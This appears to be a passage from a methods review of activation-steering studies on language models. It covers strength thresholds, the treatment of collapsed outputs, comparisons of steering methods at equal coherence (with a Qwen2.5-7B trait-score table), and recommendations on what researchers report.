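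Studies also define thresholds differently. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets the strength for each SAE feature at the point where a judge gives the model's first attempts an average score of 30 out of 100. A threshold based on a judge's score is not interchangeable with one based on how often a behaviour occurs, even for the same feature.

Thresholds also depend on how researchers treat collapsed text. *Look Before You Steer* excludes answers that have fewer than five tokens, repeat a token more than 15 times in a row, or are extremely improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of the measurements. As in the study of harmful answers, the remaining prompts may not be typical, so readers need to know how many answers were excluded at each strength.

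### Comparing methods at equal coherence

Comparing two steering methods at the same coefficient is rarely fair, because one may change the activations much more than the other. An established alternative is to plot success against coherence. Bhalla and colleagues steered four models towards ten topics, such as yoga, and counted an output as successful if it mentioned the topic. Endless repetition of "yoga" would count as a success, so they also had a language model rate coherence. Its ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.71 to 0.94. Asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interpretability methods they tested.

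Heyman and Vandeputte compare methods at a fixed level of coherence. They search strengths between 0 and 10, starting at the midpoint. If coherence is above the target, they continue in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. After about ten rounds, they estimate the trait score at the target by interpolating between the scores at the nearest coherence levels above and below it.

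The choice of level can change which method looks best. The table shows trait scores for three steering vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each vector acts at one layer on the answer tokens. The last column uses the model's coherence when prompted to show the trait, which is evidently a stricter standard, since all three scores are lower.

| How researchers obtained the vector | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
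|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Training to match the activations that a prompt produces | 73.5 | 50.5 |
| Training to make answers with the trait more likely | 70.9 | 52.3 |

The order reverses completely. The differences at a coherence of 80 are small and may be due to chance, but difference of means is clearly worse at the stricter level. A comparison at one level of coherence therefore has the same weakness as a test at one strength, and the whole curve of trait score against coherence is more informative. The search also relies on coherence falling steadily as strength increases. If coherence recovers at some strengths, several strengths can meet the target, and the search may return any one of them.

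### What to report

The table lists what readers would need to judge a claim about a direction, and whether researchers already report it.

| What to report | What it reveals | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The signed effect curve, with its spread over prompts | Reversals, and prompts that respond in opposite ways | Established in some studies |
| The range sampled, in raw and common units | Which sizes the conclusion covers | Established, though units vary |
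| The collapse point, and the number of collapsed outputs at each strength | Whether an effect disappeared or the text broke down | Established in some studies |
| First-order and total indices for each band, with standard errors | How much of a direction's effect depends on other directions | Proposal for steering |
| The same tests on random directions | Whether any push of that length would have the same effect | Established in some studies |
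| Directions and prompts that showed no effect | How selective the reported successes are | Established for thresholds in *Look Before You Steer* |

Researchers still often summarise the curve with a single number. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the steerability score, the slope of a fitted line. The score is a useful addition to the curve but cannot replace it.

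Pushes along random directions should be the same length as the push along the candidate direction, rather than the same multiple of each direction's natural spread. If the natural spread is 2 along the candidate and 0.5 along a random direction, pushing by one spread moves the activation four times as far along the candidate. The candidate could then seem special only because its push was longer.

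### Arbitrary ranges and the analyst's choices

The indices depend on ranges that the researcher picks. So does the result of every other intervention, since a gradient describes a range of almost no width and a test at one strength describes a single point. Measured limits, such as natural percentiles and the collapse point, are less arbitrary than round coefficients. The researcher still has to make some choices, because the natural range on computer code may differ from the range on conversation, and the collapse point depends on how collapse is defined.

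Researchers can test how much these choices matter by moving the limits. In the toy function, narrowing the range of both inputs from ±3 to ±2.4 changes the total index of a from 62.5% to 66% and that of b from 84% to 78%. b still ranks higher, so the conclusion that it matters more does not depend on which of these limits is used. If the ranking does change in such a test, researchers should report the range at which it changes.

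A more serious concern is that a larger design gives the analyst more chances to find a striking result. Testing 20 directions in two bands with three output measures gives 120 results. At the usual 5% significance level, about six would look significant by chance even if no direction had any effect. The researcher should therefore name the main measure and band in advance, and use separate prompts for choosing directions and for testing them. *The Confidence Manifold* uses separate questions, finding its direction with 200 and evaluating it on 617 others.

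Studies that report only one strength also have this problem. A researcher may have tried ten strengths and published the best, and readers cannot tell. If the researcher publishes the plan and the complete curves, readers can at least see which strengths the researcher tried and how many failed.
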